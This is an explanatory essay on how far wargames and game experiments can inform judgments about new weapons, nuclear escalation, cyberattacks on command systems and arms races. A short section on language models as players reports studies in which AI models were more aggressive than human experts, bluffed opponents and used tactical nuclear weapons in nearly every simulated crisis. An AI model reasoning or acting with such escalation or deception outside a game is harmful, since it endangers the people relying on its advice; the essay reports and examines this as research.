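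Brian Train published *Ukraine Crisis* on 16 March 2014, just before fighting began in eastern Ukraine. He later added airfields, a separate Sevastopol and more options short of combat, and judged the original "half right and half wrong".

People may compare missile attacks on ships in the Red Sea and the Gulf with Millennium Challenge 2002, in which Red's surprise salvo overwhelmed a fleet close to shore. A destroyer that shoots down a few missiles at a time for months provides good evidence of how often its defences work, but not of what would happen if dozens arrived together with little warning. A fair comparison would have to account for the number of missiles in each salvo, the distance to the launchers and the state of the ships' defences, some of which the operators had switched off in 2002. A successful speedboat attack would not vindicate the exercise either, because Van Riper attributed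 little of Red's success to small boats in his own report.

### Which games people remember

A few celebrated successes are weak evidence of how often games are right. Suppose 200 games each produce one clear forecast, and 60 of the forecasts, or 30 per cent, come true. If historians describe half of the successes but only a tenth of the failures, readers will hear of 30 successes and 14 failures, and games will seem to be right 68 per cent of the time.

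Something like this happened with Sigma. In October 1985, the Los Angeles Times reported one of the 1964 games under the headline *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*. A game that had forecast a quick victory would hardly have made news 21 years later. Schneider's other example of an ignored warning is Desert Crossing, a 1990s game about how hard it would be to rebuild Iraq after an invasion. People also remember that game because of what followed.

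Records of failed games survive too when they make a good story, as with the game before Midway in which the dice were overruled. Curry was looking for errors, so his collection cannot be used to estimate a failure rate either. Games whose forecasts were dull, vague or overtaken by events are the most likely to be lost. Even for the Sigma series, Schneider's team cannot find the 1963 game.

Curry wants researchers to compare large samples of old games with what happened afterwards. This is becoming easier because the Hoover Institution has collected more than 3,000 wargaming documents and put 600 to 700 of them online, including many of the Naval War College's games. Researchers could choose games at random and write down each forecast before looking up the result. They could also keep a separate count of the warnings that leaders heeded, because events can no longer test those.

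## Can repeated games run as experiments show how people respond to new weapons?

Researchers can compare an old game with events only if something like the war in its scenario takes place. With an experiment, they can study the narrower question of how one factor affects players' choices without waiting for a war. They have many groups play the same scenario, change one factor for some groups at random, and compare the groups' choices.

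Suppose forty groups each play the government of an island that has received an ultimatum. Twenty groups, chosen at random, read a briefing that says the navy has forty drone boats. The other twenty read the same briefing with no mention of the boats. If fifteen of the groups with boats reject the ultimatum and only seven of the others do, the boats are probably the reason, because a random draw is unlikely to put nearly all the hot-headed players in one set of groups. The experiment can show what people do when they believe they have the boats, but it cannot show whether the boats work, because the players know only what the briefing tells them.

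Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) write in *Wargaming for International Relations Research* that political scientists increasingly use wargames in their research. Some run new games, and others study the records of old ones, as Reid Pauly did with 26 games from the Cold War. New games are better for finding causes because researchers can change one factor, which they can't do in a game that has already been played. Both kinds have what the article calls ecological validity, meaning that the setting resembles the one where people really make such decisions. Like advisers in a crisis, players argue around a table and run short of time, whereas survey respondents answer alone.

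Researchers often remove the opponent and the referee to keep the runs comparable. This prevents the referee's rulings from affecting the result, but it also removes the second side making its own decisions, which Schelling thought essential to a game. If each team makes one plan and then stops, its decisions do not change what happens next. By a strict definition, such an event is hardly a wargame and is closer to a survey that groups answer after a long discussion.

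### Losing a drone or losing a crew

*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) describes a small experiment that shows the method at its simplest, with seven games and 28 players, all with military experience. Teams of three to five acted as planners at an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to propose a response to an incident. In every game, the fictional state of Katunia shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died.

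All three teams in the crewed games recommended a military strike, and none of the four drone teams did. The drone teams proposed diplomatic protests, a show of force, fighter escorts for later flights, or moving the flights further from the border. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have recommended a strike anyway, there would be a 1 in 35 chance that all three were in the crewed games.

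Lin-Greenberg gives more weight to what the players said than to statistics, because seven games are too few for statistical conclusions. The drone teams joked about the loss, and one officer asked, "Where do you bury the survivors?" They also worried more than expected about looking weak, but concluded that a drone was not worth a war. An Army colonel on one of the teams that had lost a crew announced that "the gloves are off", and two of those three teams sent forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. The players' remarks help explain the counts and also show disagreement that is missing from them. One officer whose team had lost a crew argued against using force immediately, but his teammates overruled him.

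In the game, the people aboard the crewed aircraft died, so players may have been responding to the deaths rather than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. A follow-up survey of 158 American officers varied whether the pilot was dead, captured or rescued, and each officer chose a response on a scale from doing nothing to a limited airstrike. On average, the officers wanted a stronger response to the loss of a crewed aircraft even when the pilot survived. Deaths alone therefore do not explain the difference, although officers may react to a captured pilot for reasons that have little to do with the aircraft.

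Real incidents fit the pattern. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia did not visibly retaliate. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. But Lin-Greenberg uses these incidents to introduce the question, so they are not an independent test of the answer.

Even if the result is right, drones may not make war less likely, because the experiment measured the reaction to one loss and not how many losses there would be. Governments may send drones where they would not risk a pilot, and a rival that expects little retaliation may shoot at them more freely, as another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames indicated. Suppose, with invented figures, that over ten years a rival would shoot down one aircraft if they were crewed and five if they were drones. If the victim retaliated with a strike after 60 per cent of crewed losses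 and 15 per cent of drone losses, drones would lead to more strikes, 0.75 on average instead of 0.6.

Lin-Greenberg also writes that wargames "are not predictive" and can show only that an action is plausible. A government might lose patience after repeated losses, and one with few drones might lose it sooner. All the players had American military experience, and elected leaders might care more about public opinion than these players did.

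### A way into the enemy's nuclear command system

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a much larger experiment on a weapon that few people outside government could observe directly. The 580 players, in 115 teams, took part in the United States, Norway, Argentina, Thailand and online. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour over a border region.

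The researchers varied what teams knew about cyberattacks on nuclear command systems, which leaders use to control and launch nuclear weapons. Some teams had an "exploit", a secret way to cut off the neighbour's ability to launch. Others had a vulnerability, meaning that the neighbour had such an exploit against them. The remaining teams had both or neither. The handouts describing the exploit and the vulnerability used nearly the same words. Both said that an attack would probably succeed and that nobody knew how long its effects would last.

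Scholars had given reasons to expect three different results. Teams with a vulnerability might fire first because they feared losing their weapons, or the same uncertainty might make them cautious. The exploit might instead be the greater danger, because it could make teams too confident in an attack.

Each team filled in a plan by choosing from sixteen kinds of action and explaining its aims. It then faced a second, more serious crisis, in which the neighbour had invaded and was considering a nuclear attack.

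| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the second crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. In the second, 9 per cent did, or at most about ten teams, and all of them had the exploit. If the four versions of the game had equal numbers of teams, chance alone would put all of those teams in the versions with the exploit about one time in a thousand. The gap between 21 and 11 per cent is much less certain, because it amounts to about three teams. If 28 teams had only the vulnerability and none used nuclear weapons, the true rate for such teams could still be as high as about 10 per cent.

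The written plans help explain the pattern. In the second crisis, 43 teams wrote about destroying or disabling the neighbour's nuclear forces. Of these, 20 planned to use the cyberattack alone, 19 combined it with other attacks such as air strikes, and four relied only on other means. The exploit seems to have made a broader attack look feasible. Teams that knew they were vulnerable tended to hold back, and some players explained that they doubted their own weapons would work. No team wrote in its plan that it would use nuclear weapons because it feared its own vulnerability.

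But some teams responded to the vulnerability by giving junior commanders authority to launch or handing the decision to an automatic system, so that a cyberattack could not stop them from retaliating. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if anyone successfully attacked the command system itself. Such arrangements could start a war by accident, but the game stopped after each plan, so no accident could happen. A researcher who counted only nuclear strikes would have recorded these teams as cautious.

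Schneider and colleagues attribute the exploit's effect to overconfidence, but overconfidence is harder to show than the effect itself. The handout had told players that the attack would probably succeed, so they had good reason to believe it. No referee decided whether the attack worked, so there was no real success rate to compare with their confidence. The teams without the exploit provide better evidence. In the second crisis, just over 30 per cent of them still planned a cyberattack on the neighbour's nuclear command, and some made it the centrepiece of their plans.

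The researchers deliberately made the exploit stronger than a real one is likely to be. They point out that a single cyberattack could have so great an effect only on a centralised command system with few backups. The experiment is therefore evidence about what cabinets might do if they thought they had such a weapon, but not evidence that anyone has one.

The long discussion seemed to make people pay attention. Schneider and colleagues compared online players with people who read the same material in a survey, and 97.5 per cent of the players answered questions about the scenario correctly, against 73 per cent of the survey group. However, the invented setting was not entirely neutral, since 59 per cent of players said afterwards they had thought of a particular real country, though they named many different ones.

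The study left open how expertise and unequal power would change the results. The wider question of when cyber operations make nuclear war more likely is also unsettled. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, still describes the usual assumptions about it as contradictory.

### Smaller nuclear weapons

Supporters of low-yield nuclear weapons argue that a believable threat of limited use deters attacks. Critics reply that a weapon that kills fewer civilians is easier to use. In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) tested how these weapons affect players' behavior in SIGNAL, an online game in which three people compete on a map of hexagons. They collected data from 425 games with 1,275 players, including students and people who do small paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

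Players of SIGNAL score points by building towns and bases, gathering resources and keeping their territory, normally over five rounds. Two of the three countries have nuclear weapons. In 209 games, they had only high-yield weapons, each of which permanently destroys six hexagons. In the other 216, they also had a low-yield weapon that destroys one hexagon and another that disables whatever stands on one. SIGNAL is a wargame even by the strict definition, because players can bluff, form alliances and retaliate, and the rules decide every outcome without a referee.

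The additional weapons made almost no difference to how often players used nuclear weapons. The article's figures work out to nuclear use in 152 of the 209 games with only high-yield weapons and 158 of the 216 with both kinds, or 73 per cent in each case. Reddie and Goldblum express this as a 2 per cent rise in the odds of nuclear use, meaning the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not.

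That result does not show that small weapons are harmless, because even 425 games could easily miss an effect large enough to alarm a government. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change, calculated from the standard error in the article, runs from a fall of about a third in the odds to a rise of more than half.

In 41 games, players used nuclear weapons only in the last round, when no rival could retaliate in a later round. Rubel noticed the same problem in professional games. If the last round is left out, nuclear use occurred in 61 per cent of games with only high-yield weapons and 66 per cent of games with both kinds. That gap is larger than when the last round is counted, but it is still well within the range of chance.

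Reddie and Goldblum then surveyed 208 people about similar crises and got a different result. The share who recommended nuclear use rose from about 33 per cent with only high-yield weapons to 64 per cent with both kinds. They describe this as roughly three times as likely, but the share only about doubled, while the odds more than tripled.

The menu of options may account for part of the rise. Respondents could recommend as many actions as they liked, and the researchers counted anyone who chose at least one of three nuclear options. If people tick each option 20 per cent of the time without much thought, 20 per cent will choose a nuclear option when the list has one, and 49 per cent will choose at least one when it has three. The effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers counted only people whose first choice was a nuclear option, which fits this explanation.

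The survey supports the idea that people use small nuclear weapons in place of large ones. The article also finds support in the games, but they offer hardly any, since players used high-yield weapons in 71 per cent of games without the small weapons and 69 per cent with them.

In the study of drones, the survey and the games agreed, which made the result more believable. In this study they differed, and the data do not show which is closer to how a government would behave. A researcher who ran only the survey would have reported a strong effect. Reddie and Goldblum conclude that there is limited support for the view that these weapons make nuclear use more likely, and they call for research on how a game's design affects its results.

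### How the design of a game changes decisions

Players used nuclear weapons in 73 per cent of SIGNAL games, 9 per cent of Schneider's second crises and two of the 26 Cold War games that Pauly studied. These differences are too large for the weapons to explain. SIGNAL's players competed for points on an abstract map, alone at their screens, while the others had to persuade a team. A percentage from one of these games is therefore weak evidence of how often a government would use nuclear weapons. Comparing two versions of the same game is more informative, because both share the same peculiarities.

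Even that comparison depends on the game's design. Players who are rewarded only with points may treat a small bomb as another game piece, while a cabinet that has to explain its decisions to allies may not. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that there is very little research on what makes one wargame design better than another.

In a 1964 RAND report, Averch and Lavin called their three crisis games experiments, and they changed the structure each time to correct faults in the previous one. The first game, about northern Europe, was compressed into two afternoons, and the two sides revealed their plans to each other in a joint seminar. The second, about Berlin, lasted a week and kept the teams apart. In the third, set in southern Europe, the teams met on alternate mornings for two weeks, and the American team had separate political and military sections.

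In all three, Red and Blue could communicate only by formal notes or a hotline, and control screened every message. Neither side could sound out ambassadors or hold private conversations that it could later deny. Players came to see a note without a military move as a sign of weakness, so they sent troops along with their notes, and the other side took the troops as proof that they were willing to fight. Red usually answered each step with an equal one. Blue then decided that small steps were useless and took larger ones.

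Averch and Lavin thought that the rules about messages explained much of the games' rapid escalation, though they did not rule out that a real crisis in Europe might escalate just as far. An analyst who saw only the record might have concluded that superpowers escalate quickly. Averch and Lavin gave a similar warning about the small countries, which control played while knowing both sides' secrets. In the third game, control told Blue that one of these countries had not answered its message, and told Red that the country was wavering. Red then indicated that it would accept Blue's terms. Control changed the country's behaviour to keep the exercise going, which removed a possible peaceful ending from the record.

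Dividing Blue into sections also affected the game. In *Dilemmas in the Politico-Military Conduct of Escalating Crises*, Averch and Lavin (1965) found that political and military players saw the crisis differently and that the military's actions did not always match the politicians' decisions. A game with one team per country could not have revealed these differences.

The location, the players and the rules all changed together, so these games were not experiments in the modern sense. But a researcher could easily test the idea about messages by running the same crisis sixty times, letting half of the pairs of teams talk privately, and seeing whether those pairs escalated less. If they did, analysts would have a reason to give less weight to escalation in any game that restricts talk.

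### Are the players anything like leaders?

Critics of these experiments most often object that the players are students, online workers and mid-level officers rather than presidents. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Lin-Greenberg cites research suggesting that elites and other people behave differently, including a 2006 study by Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz, but also cites work by Joshua Kertzer suggesting that the gap is smaller than others have claimed. In the Cold War games Pauly studied, elite players were more reluctant than other players to use nuclear weapons, which supports the view that elites behave differently.

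Reddie and Goldblum used data on players' education, occupation and claimed knowledge of nuclear issues to check whether expertise made a difference. Games with more players who had relevant backgrounds or claimed such knowledge had about the same rate of nuclear use. This is somewhat reassuring, but a job in national security is a weak proxy for experience of leading a government. The more detailed results were also mixed. Each additional player with a national security background raised the odds that someone would use a high-yield weapon by about 40 per cent, while players who claimed knowledge of the subject were somewhat less likely to use nuclear weapons first. With so many comparisons, one or two would probably look significant by chance.

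Schneider's sample was more senior. More than half of the players had at least fifteen years' professional experience, about 15 per cent had expertise in cyber operations, and a similar share had expertise in nuclear matters. The online version included people ranging from students to a former head of state. Schneider and colleagues note that both experts and students chose to use the exploit. They do not report whether the exploit changed experts' decisions as much as other players', and they leave the role of expertise to later research.

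That omission matters because the objection applies more strongly to some conclusions than to others. Suppose 60 per cent of student groups reject an ultimatum when they have the drone boats and 40 per cent reject it without them. Ministers might be more cautious, rejecting it 30 per cent of the time with the boats and 10 per cent without. The students' results would then overstate how often ministers stand firm but still give the correct effect of the boats, which is 20 percentage points in both groups. They would mislead a researcher about that effect only if the boats changed ministers' decisions by a different amount, for instance if ministers rejected the ultimatum 10 per cent of the time with or without them.

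To check this, a researcher has to run both versions with both kinds of player and compare the boats' effect on each kind. Detecting a 20-point gap between those two effects takes about four times as many groups as detecting a 20-point effect of the boats. Few researchers can recruit that many ministers. Reddie (2024) still listed elite versus non-elite players among the method's open questions.

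For some questions, the right experts are easier to find. A team of students who had lost an aircraft might not have thought of sending troops to recover the crew's bodies, but the officers in Lin-Greenberg's games regarded it as an obligation. Officers like these draft the options that reach a president, so the experiment is fairly good evidence about the advice a president would get. It doesn't show what a president would do with that advice or what a Chinese or Russian staff would recommend.

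### Language models as players

A language model can play a game in minutes, so a researcher who could run only seven games with officers can run thousands with software. But as with any repeated game, more runs do not correct a bias they all share. Ten thousand runs could measure one model's behaviour to within a percentage point and still be a poor guide to how a cabinet would behave.

The runs are not fully independent, because copies of one language model have the same tendencies in every game. Using more models only partly solves this, because companies train them on much of the same text.

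In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues tested whether language models behave like people by giving the same game, a fictional crisis between the United States and China, to 214 national security experts and several OpenAI models of the time. The models' choices were broadly similar to the experts', but they differed on particular actions and could be more aggressive. When the researchers had a model write out a discussion among the players, the simulated players agreed with one another far too readily. Telling the model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

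Those models are long out of date, so their results don't show how current ones would play. It is still worth checking whether any newer model also fails to represent different kinds of people, because disagreement is much of what a team adds. In the drone games, an officer who opposed a strike at least made his colleagues argue for it.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer AI models play rival leaders in nuclear crises. The models bluffed, reasoned at length about what their opponents believed, and used tactical nuclear weapons in nearly every game. None ever chose to give way, though they sometimes reduced the level of violence. Payne considers such simulations useful for strategic analysis if researchers calibrate them against what is known about human reasoning.

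The escalation could have had several causes. The models may have learned from strategic writing and fiction in which crises get worse. The instructions may have told them to win. A list of actions with many violent steps and few peaceful ones would push any player to escalate, as the restricted messages did at RAND. Or one model may have been reacting sensibly to an aggressive opponent. A researcher can separate these causes by changing one at a time, for example by keeping the model and rewriting the list. Such tests can show what makes a model escalate, but researchers still need the outside comparison that League and Dawson call for to find out whether people would escalate for the same reasons.

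A more modest use of models is to explore variations before people play. The navy could have a model play 500 versions of its ultimatum scenario with different warning times, allies and numbers of boats. Suppose the model's choices hardly change with the number of boats but reverse when the warning time falls below two days. Warning time would then be a good candidate for the one factor to vary when the navy invites forty groups of people to play, though the navy still would not know what a cabinet would do.

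## Can a game reproduce a competition that takes years?

In the experiments on drones, cyberattacks and small nuclear weapons, players began with a weapon that had already been paid for and worked. Most combat games, including the ones about Taiwan, also start after the weapons have been developed. Such games can provide evidence about how people use a weapon, but a technology race also involves how the weapon was developed and what the rival was building in the meantime.

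To represent the race, designers need rules for things that a combat game can ignore. Suppose the navy wants to play the ten years before its forty drone boats enter service, with one turn per year. Blue needs a limited budget, so that buying boats leaves less money for destroyers. Research has to be uncertain. If Blue pays each year for a one in four chance of getting the boats' targeting software to work, about a quarter of Blue teams will still be waiting after five years. The shipyard then takes three years to deliver. Red's spies may report sixty boats when there are twenty, and a new government in Blue's capital may cancel the programme halfway through. The game also needs many turns, so that Red has time to respond to Blue and Blue has time to respond to that.

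Each of these rules contains a number that somebody has to choose. An old mathematical model shows how much can depend on such numbers.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson was an English meteorologist and pacifist who applied mathematics to the causes of war. He described an arms race between two countries with a pair of equations, which Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, write as:

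dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, and dx/dt is how fast the first country's level is changing. The term ky is the first country's reaction to its rival, which makes it add arms faster when the rival has more. The term ax is the burden of the arms it already has, which slows its buildup. The constant g is hostility, which makes the country arm even if the rival has nothing. In the second equation, l, b and h are the corresponding constants for the other country.

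If ab is greater than kl, the burden outweighs the fear and each country's arms settle at a fixed level. If ab is less than kl and the countries are hostile, their arms grow without limit.

Suppose both countries start with 20 units of arms and adjust once a year, with a and b at 0.5 and g and h at 10. In the stable case, k and l are 0.25. In the first year, each country adds 5 units because of its rival and 10 because of hostility, and cuts 10 because of the burden, ending with 25. In the runaway case, k and l are 0.75, so each country adds 15 units because of its rival and ends the first year with 35.

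| Year | Each country's arms, stable case | Each country's arms, runaway case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 25 | 35 |
| 2 | 29 | 54 |
| 3 | 32 | 77 |
| 5 | 35 | 143 |
| 10 | 39 | 519 |

The stable pair never goes above 40. The only difference between the columns is how strongly each side reacts to the other.

Delay can destabilize even the stable case. Faria and Martynyuk study a version in which both countries act on outdated figures, because intelligence, parliamentary debates and factory building all take time. By their formula, the stable pair above remains stable only if the delay is less than about 2.1 years. With a longer delay, a country that has fallen behind overshoots, corrects itself too late, and swings further each time. Hill had earlier put the limit three times too high. Faria and Martynyuk conclude that peace is impossible beyond the limit even if both sides want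 it, but their model doesn't support this conclusion because it represents arms levels but not wars.

The equations also leave out most of what distinguishes a technology race from a race in numbers. Intriligator objected that models in Richardson's tradition could not handle how technology, strategy and crisis stability affect one another. A game can at least include all three factors.

### A race written into the rules

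Suppose the designers of the drone boat game set a yearly upkeep cost per boat that leads each team to retire half its fleet every year. Each team also adds 0.4 boats a year for each boat its rival has. With hostility at 10 as before, both fleets level off at 100. If the designers make upkeep cheaper, so that teams retire only 30 per cent of their boats, both fleets grow without limit, even though the players and their fears are the same. An observer would report that the rivals had raced, but the change in upkeep cost caused the race.

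The players' reaction to each other could still be a real finding. If they match the rival when the rules don't require it and the scoring doesn't reward it, the researcher has learned something about the players. But it is hard to separate their reaction from the incentives the designers gave them.

A standing claim can enter through the rules in the same way. For the American debate over selling computers to the Soviet Union, Paxson (1975), in *Computers and Strategic Advantage*, built a mathematical game with no human players. Each side chooses how much of its nuclear force to modernise by 1982, and the model finds the pair of choices at which neither side would gain by changing only its own. For parity, the United States would have to modernise 33 per cent of its force if the Soviet Union developed its technology unaided, and 95 per cent if large transfers brought the Soviet Union up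 to the American level.

These figures depend on how fast each side's weapons improve. Paxson estimated that computing power doubled every six years in the United States and every ten in the Soviet Union. To convert this into growth in military technology, he used constants of 0.0025 for the United States and 0.0015 for the Soviet Union, which he chose because the results seemed "intuitively about right". He wrote that he had no other defence for the choice. With these constants, military technology doubles about every 24 years in the United States and every 30 in the Soviet Union.

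Paxson's model measures power by multiplying the number of force units by the square of their technology level. If both sides modernised all their forces to 1976 standards, 1,000 American units would have about 32 per cent more power than 1,500 Soviet ones. But if Soviet technology doubled every 27 years instead of every 30, the American lead would disappear. Nobody had measured the growth of military technology that precisely. Paxson set out his assumptions so that others could criticise them, and warned against using the model to predict the outcome of a nuclear exchange.

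The Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear Games* should be read with the same care. In this game about a world with many nuclear powers, players were more willing to give up offensive weapons as missile defences spread. Heritage, a conservative Washington think tank, supports missile defence. As in the experiments on new weapons, the players' choices cannot show how well real defences would work. If real defences worked less well than the players believed, governments might keep the weapons that the players gave up.

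### SAFE and the forces of 1972

Olaf Helmer, who helped design the mathematicians' Cold War Game at RAND, also worked with his colleague Thomas Brown on SAFE (Strategy and Force Evaluation), a game about building forces rather than using them. One side planned American nuclear forces over ten years and the other planned Soviet ones. According to *Counterforce and Damage-Limiting Capability in Central War, 1970* (Hoffman, Averch and colleagues, 1963), a once-secret RAND report for the Air Force, the players decided what to research, buy and deploy, and how they would attack. Analysts then made what the report calls a crude evaluation of how the resulting forces would perform in wars that broke out at various times.

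RAND played SAFE six times in 1962. Hoffman and colleagues describe six documented cases. The American aim ranged from being able to punish an attacker to a "splendid" first strike that would destroy most Soviet forces before they could be used. American budgets ranged from well below actual spending to about three times actual spending, and Soviet aims and budgets varied as widely. Changing so much between cases was a sensible way to explore many futures with six games, but it means readers cannot tell from the results what any single change did.

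RAND later checked SAFE against history, which few designers of such games have done. Brown and Paxson (1975), in *A Retrospective Look at Some Strategy and Force Evaluation Games*, compared the forces that the players had built with those that the two countries really built over the ten years. They gave four main reasons for the differences:

- Governments changed their policies in ways the players had not foreseen.
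- Technology developed in ways they had not foreseen either.
- The game offered too small a menu of choices.
- Players developed new weapons and scrapped old ones unrealistically fast.

The last of these came from ignoring normal delays and the secondary jobs that armed forces find for ageing weapons. The B-52 bomber, for example, entered service to carry nuclear bombs to the Soviet Union, but spent much of the Vietnam War dropping conventional ones. A player who needed money for new missiles might have retired it.

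Better rules could fix the speed and the menu of options. Somebody could replay SAFE from 1962 with realistic delays and see how much closer the forces came to those of 1972. But no rule could have supplied the unexpected policies and inventions, and a longer game allows more of them to occur. Designers can include random surprises, but only ones they can imagine.

SAFE also deliberately left out domestic politics. It had no role-playing or bureaucratic manoeuvring, and covered only the rational consequences of a given policy, budget and amount of intelligence. In the Soviet Union, the interests of the separate services also shaped which weapons were built. Air defence was a separate service with great influence, and the Ground Forces, which had less interest in intercontinental attack than the US Air Force, at first controlled the strategic missiles. A player who asked only which weapons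 would best counter the United States could easily have built a different force from the real Soviet one. *Long-term military competition, past, present, and future* (Shishko, 1979) recounts how research on the way organisations shape such choices grew after SAFE.

Hoffman and colleagues already knew about this problem. They wrote that simple models of Soviet behaviour "have poor records as predictors", and that it was not enough to ask what Americans would do in the Soviets' place. So they considered three possible Soviet forces for 1970. Brown and Paxson say that RAND played SAFE for orientation, not forecasting. SAFE's errors therefore don't reflect badly on its designers, but they are a good reason not to treat the forces in such a game as a prediction.

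In *Some systemic effects of the spread of nuclear weapons technology*, Richard Brody (1963) used a student simulation to study how the spread of the bomb would change relations between countries. He skipped the race and gave the bomb to several countries at once, so the simulation could not be evidence about which countries would get it or how quickly. He could have made the students' governments fund uncertain research instead, but a designer who lets the race unfold gives up some internal validity. Every run would have had different nuclear powers at different times, which would have made the runs much harder to compare.

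### Missiles and factories in the laboratory

To get comparable results, the psychologists Pilisuk, Potter and colleagues, in *War Hawks and Peace Doves* (1965), reduced the arms race to a choice that 64 pairs of male students could make 55 times. Each student sat in a booth with twenty poker chips, out of sight of his partner, and decided how many to turn from white to blue. For half of the pairs, a white side stood for a missile, a blue side for a factory and the board for a country, while the other half played with chips that had no assigned meaning.

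Each chip that a player turned cost him one unit of money and gave his partner two:

payoff = 2 × partner's factories − own factories

If both players converted all twenty missiles, each earned 20 units. If neither converted any, they earned nothing. If one converted all his missiles and the other converted none, the first lost 20 and the second gained 40. Whatever his partner did, a player made more money on that play by keeping all his missiles, although both did better if both disarmed than if neither did. This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory.

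By the last five plays, 26 pairs had disarmed almost completely, 17 were keeping almost all their missiles, and 21 were somewhere in between. The missile theme made no apparent difference, since 13 of the disarmed pairs had played with missiles and 13 with plain chips. With only 32 pairs in each group, though, a difference of more than 20 percentage points could have gone undetected. Still, the result suggests that the payoffs influenced the students more than the missile theme did. Applying it to real arms races requires arguing that governments face similar payoffs.

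Personality barely predicted which pairs would disarm, although pairs in which both players tolerated ambiguity well were more likely to. Early play was a better predictor. In the first five plays, members of the pairs that later disarmed converted an average of 8.5 missiles per play, against 4.8 for those that ended up heavily armed. One player usually had to disarm first and lose money, and this tended to lead to cooperation only if the partner soon disarmed too. One student thought his partner was stupid for letting him win, then realised that the partner was trying to persuade him to build factories too.

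*Experimenting with the Arms Race* (Pilisuk, 1984) added inspections and surprise attacks. Players could ask to inspect the other side's weapons before the final move, and some used inspections to deceive. Some also launched surprise attacks out of fear, even when an attack had almost no chance of success. In two versions, a programmed opponent replaced the other player and either copied the player's last move or was conciliatory. Both strategies moved players markedly towards disarmament. Because the researcher controlled the opponent's strategy, this is fairly strong evidence that it affected how these players armed.

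Small changes to the rules can have large effects here too. In the experiment in *The Costs of Conflict*, people repeatedly chose how much to invest in arms and then whether to cooperate or fight. They cooperated nearly a third more when the damage from fighting depended on how heavily they had armed than when it did not. A designer who makes every war equally damaging may therefore get more fighting.

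These experiments involve little technology. The missiles in the 1965 game never improve, nobody has to invent them, and a player can dismantle all twenty in one move. The experiments are better evidence about trust between rivals than about how rivals develop weapons.

### Hedgemony

RAND returned to the subject with *Hedgemony*, a board game in which players manage forces around the world over several simulated years. Its researchers designed the game to help the Pentagon prepare its 2018 National Defense Strategy. In September 2020 it became the first wargame RAND had offered for sale outside the government, at $250 (The Washington Times, 2020).

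A speaker in *Hedgemony* (2020), RAND's video about the game, explains that combat games help show how one military would do against another but are "not at all helpful" for setting priorities across regions and over time. Players of *Hedgemony* have to choose between developing new forces, keeping existing ones ready, positioning them, and using them. The board shows the regional commands of the US armed forces instead of countries. Each player controls one of six international actors, according to the Military.com article *A Think Tank Just Created a Board Game*, and cards introduce events that the players did not plan for.

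Blue has to state a defence policy at the start. University XP's *Want to Learn How the Pentagon Works?* (2020) describes a demonstration in which Blue chose to protect America's technological lead and create a small force for sudden crises. Later turns can show whether Blue sticks to its policy when a crisis makes other spending look more urgent.

Chris Dougherty, who worked on the strategy, says in RAND's video that reactions to the game helped his colleagues develop that strategy. This is believable evidence that the game was influential, but it doesn't show that the game was accurate. University XP points out that Red exists mainly to make the game educational and challenging for Blue, so Red's purchases are weak evidence of what China or Russia would buy. RAND describes the game as a way to teach defence professionals about trade-offs, which is a more modest aim than finding out who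 would win a race.

### Ten years in an afternoon

Compressing years of competition into a short game can change what players decide. Students at the Marine Corps War College played *Hedgemony* for two days in the 2021 academic year, and the Pacific Council offered it to members as an evening's entertainment in August 2026. The designers of Intelligence Rising, a game about companies and governments competing over AI, also had to fit years of development into a few hours.

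Pilisuk and colleagues found some evidence of this by accident. In the slow plays of their 1965 game, players reached their final position in twenty moves, turning at most two chips at a time without seeing what their partner was doing. The payoffs were the same as in the quick version, but pairs that began with fifteen slow plays were more likely to end up disarmed than pairs that began with quick ones. The researchers suspected that the slower pace gave people time to reconsider. They also acknowledged that, because everyone started fully armed, the slow version offered twenty chances to disarm instead of one. Either way, the pace affected the result, and a cabinet that has to settle a five-year weapons plan in twenty minutes may choose differently than it would after months of argument.

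Compression also keeps the same people in power. A decade includes at least two American presidential elections, but the four people playing the American government in the first turn are usually still playing it in the last. They remember every promise and insult because the first was made only a few hours earlier. This could make agreements easier to keep than in reality, or grudges harder to drop.

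Delivering weapons on the turn after a player buys them speeds up play further but lets forces change far too quickly, as SAFE's players showed. It also removes the delay that can make a stable pair of rivals unstable in Faria and Martynyuk's model, so the game may seem more stable than the race it represents.

A fixed end date discourages long-term investment. Suppose research on the drone boats takes 10 points a year for three years, after which the boats return 8 points a year. In a six-year game, a team would spend 30 points and get back 24, so it would do better not to invest. In a ten-year game, it would get back 56. A researcher who watched only the shorter game might conclude that governments neglect research. One remedy is to roll a ten-sided die after each turn and end the game on a one, so that it lasts ten turns on average but players don't know which turn will be the last. Another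 is to give credit for unfinished programmes.

The end date also affects what the researcher sees. Pilisuk and colleagues noticed that some of their undecided pairs were still moving towards cooperation when play stopped, and might have disarmed with more time. Real races can also change direction late. SAFE's ten years ended in 1972, but the American and Soviet arsenals did not peak until 1986, when they together held more than 60,000 nuclear warheads, according to Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019).

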